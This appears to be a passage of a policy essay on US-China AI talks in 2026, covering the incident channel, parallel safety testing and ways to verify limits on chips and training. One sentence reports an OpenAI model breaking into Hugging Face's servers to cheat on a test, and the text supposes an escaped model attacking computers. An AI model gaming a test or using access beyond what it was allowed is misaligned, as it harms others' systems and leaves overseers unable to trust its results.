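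The November 19 meeting in Shenzhen produced a broader promise about military AI than the nuclear one made in Lima, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. The Shenzhen promise is also more tempting to break than the nuclear one, because an army that lets AI choose targets can act faster, and officials could argue about which actions are "major".

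Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, said the next round of the dialogue was still due in November. It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

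### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its rules are missing. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

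This summer, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether Washington would now have to report a similar case to Beijing.

Some Chinese commentators want much stricter rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in its preview of the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a country that doesn't report. A penalty for not reporting would make the channel a real commitment. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has warned against anything that strong, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

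Without a penalty for silence, a government has good reasons not to report an incident, because a report would reveal a weakness and something about what its best models can do. The channel is most likely to work when the danger is already spreading to the other country. If an escaped model attacked Chinese computers, for example, a quick warning from the US government could keep China's government from treating the attack as deliberate.

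A phone line between the two governments also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead:

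1. Each country adopts safety measures because they serve its own security, whatever the other does.
2. Officials and experts share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for them, such as tests of whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape its operator's control.
3. Each side explains its rules and safeguards, so that the other doesn't assume it has none.
4. If binding agreements follow, they are a bonus.

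The two countries could learn from each other, because American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models and Chinese officials have more experience with registering and testing models before release. But a method of detecting a dangerous ability can also help someone develop it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If the technical details were too sensitive, the experts could discuss their general approach.

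Sheehan says the talks don't depend on trust, because they aim to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. A Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously may be bluffing, but a long technical discussion tends to show whether the official's side has thought about the problem.

That confidence is useful but limited. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, a country should be careful if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be careful too, so talks that raised its confidence from 60% to 70% would be enough to change its choice. But people can understand a danger well and still race, as the players of Intelligence Rising did and as did the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons program, who knew exactly how dangerous their work was.

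Parallel rules can also have the same gaps in both countries. Neither system would reliably stop a laboratory from developing a dangerous model for its own use. The American review covers hacking by closed models, and China's rules exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. Hajdari (2026) adds in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Chinese reviews don't cover changes made after a model's release.

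Sheehan also wants to keep safety separate from bargaining over chips, since a government that did safety work only as a concession would do it badly. The official talks don't separate them much. The two countries held their first AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Bessent negotiates on both AI and trade. One advantage of this arrangement is that the officials involved meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But it also makes it easy for Beijing to ask for chips in return for safety measures, or for a trade dispute to end the talks.

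### A slowdown or a world organization

A negotiated slowdown would require much more of both governments, because each would have to give up something valuable and know that the other had done so. Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would move toward such an agreement. Sheehan accepts that parallel measures might not be enough. If Lifland is right that the necessary safety work would take many years, sharing tests would help but wouldn't provide enough time to do it.

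Neither government seems interested in slowing down. Hajdari wrote in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and Trump opposes strong regulation, so parallel safety is the more realistic proposal today. It could also help prepare for a slowdown, because officials who had spent years comparing tests would find it easier to agree on what to limit.

Meanwhile, China has created its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi unveiled in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years and praised open-source AI.

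The organization could give many countries a voice they lack in talks between Washington and Beijing. Its members will have to live with frontier models they don't build. But it can't restrain the race while the United States stays outside, and it has so far promised to spread AI, not limit it. It is also part of the rivalry. The day before the launch, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable to promote American AI and to describe efforts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of money.

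### What inspectors could detect

Any agreement to limit AI development would need verification, and much of the research on verification starts with chips. A government could register every advanced chip and check where it is. To check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

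A register of AI chips is useful only if it is nearly complete. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 matched Nvidia's H100 and ran together at 40% of their top speed, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about three weeks. But the chips probably belong to many different buyers. China also makes its own chips, which inspectors could register only with its help.

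Satellites can spot the largest data centers, with their cooling equipment and power lines, but small ones are easier to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s would use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and would need more than nine months for the same training run. Hiding would slow a cheater down but not stop it, and newer chips would shorten the delay.

Inspectors need access to the computations to find out what the chips are doing. In a method the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later hands over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the results match.

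Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the registered chips were secretly being used for a forbidden model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But the sample wouldn't reveal chips missing from the register.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register and location checks | A chip that has left its declared site | What the chip is computing; unregistered chips |
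| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centers | Small sites; the purpose of large ones |
| Inspectors on site | Extra chips and altered equipment | Work done elsewhere |
| Repeating parts of a training run | A false record of that run | Better methods that need less computing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Every verification method misses something, so an agreement would need several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that some of the technology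 doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the race to superintelligence, argued in 2024 that physical inspections could often make up for missing technology. Relying on inspections would be faster, but governments dislike them more than sensors.

Recent training methods would also make it hard to enforce a rule that limited training but allowed ordinary use. Developers improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers, and most of the computing this takes looks much like the computing used to run a chatbot for customers.

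None of these methods could check the Shenzhen promise about military decisions. An inspector can count chips, but can't tell whether an officer considers each target or approves whatever the software suggests.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics expect China to cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons, and Chinese officials have reason to fear the same of the United States. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says that each country sees the other as the problem. Given today's verification tools, the fear of cheating is justified for any agreement that would forbid secret training. It is a much weaker objection to sharing safety tests, because neither side gives up anything the other could exploit by cheating.

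Secrecy is a harder problem. An inspector who can confirm that a training run is legal may also learn how to copy it, and a list of data centers could be used to choose targets for an attack. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials value the talks themselves partly for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. This gives Beijing a good reason to say little during them.

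Engineers may be able to reduce the problem. Both sides could examine a computer, seal it, and let it repeat the chosen parts of a training run, reporting only whether the results matched. Researchers have built similar devices to confirm that a nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues concluded in 2025 that verification research may itself be suitable for rivals to work on together, because it reveals relatively little about how to build powerful AI.

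Limits on AI would also affect the two countries differently. Bessent said China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, so a limit on chips at today's levels would preserve America's advantage, much as the Baruch Plan would have. A limit on the abilities of new models would instead give China time to catch up. Washington is widening the gap in chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that keeping a lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington was asking it to cooperate and to stay behind.

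Talking to the rival country can also draw suspicion at home. An American who appears with Chinese scientists risks being accused of spreading propaganda, as happened after Sanders's event. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would disclose secrets.

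Scientists from China and the West have nevertheless kept meeting through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. Participants have included Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on governments to set red lines that countries could verify.

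The participants' agreement weakens the claim that the two countries see the dangers too differently to negotiate. It also gives officials a draft answer to Yuyuan Tantian's question about what counts as a serious loss of control. But it doesn't show that officials would agree, because the participants already worry about AI and can't bind their governments.

### Would people trust an agreement?

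No experiment has tested whether an AI agreement with China would make people trust AI companies or their own government more. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey gives some reason for doubt, since neither American nor Chinese respondents favored international rules, but it didn't include a question about an agreement between the two countries.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that people can approve of an agreement without coming to trust their government more. By September 1963, about 80% of Americans supported the nuclear test ban. The share who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time was 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964, according to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The treaty might have contributed to that small rise, but so might an election or the national mood after Kennedy's assassination. By 1974, after Vietnam,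 Watergate and two more arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, the share had fallen to 36%.

An agreement with inspections could still give people better evidence of safety than they have now. A company has an interest in calling its own model safe, and a government that promotes AI has a similar interest. A Chinese inspector would have a strong reason to report American violations, so a report that found none would be better evidence than another assurance from the US government. But Americans might not believe the report, given their distrust of Chinese vaccines, and governments might keep such reports secret.

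Nobody has defined the "minimum guardrails," so they give people no such evidence. Anyone who felt safer after the Shenzhen meeting was relying on the two presidents' word. The governments could provide some evidence without revealing any secrets by publishing their definition of an incident and an annual count of the alerts each has sent.
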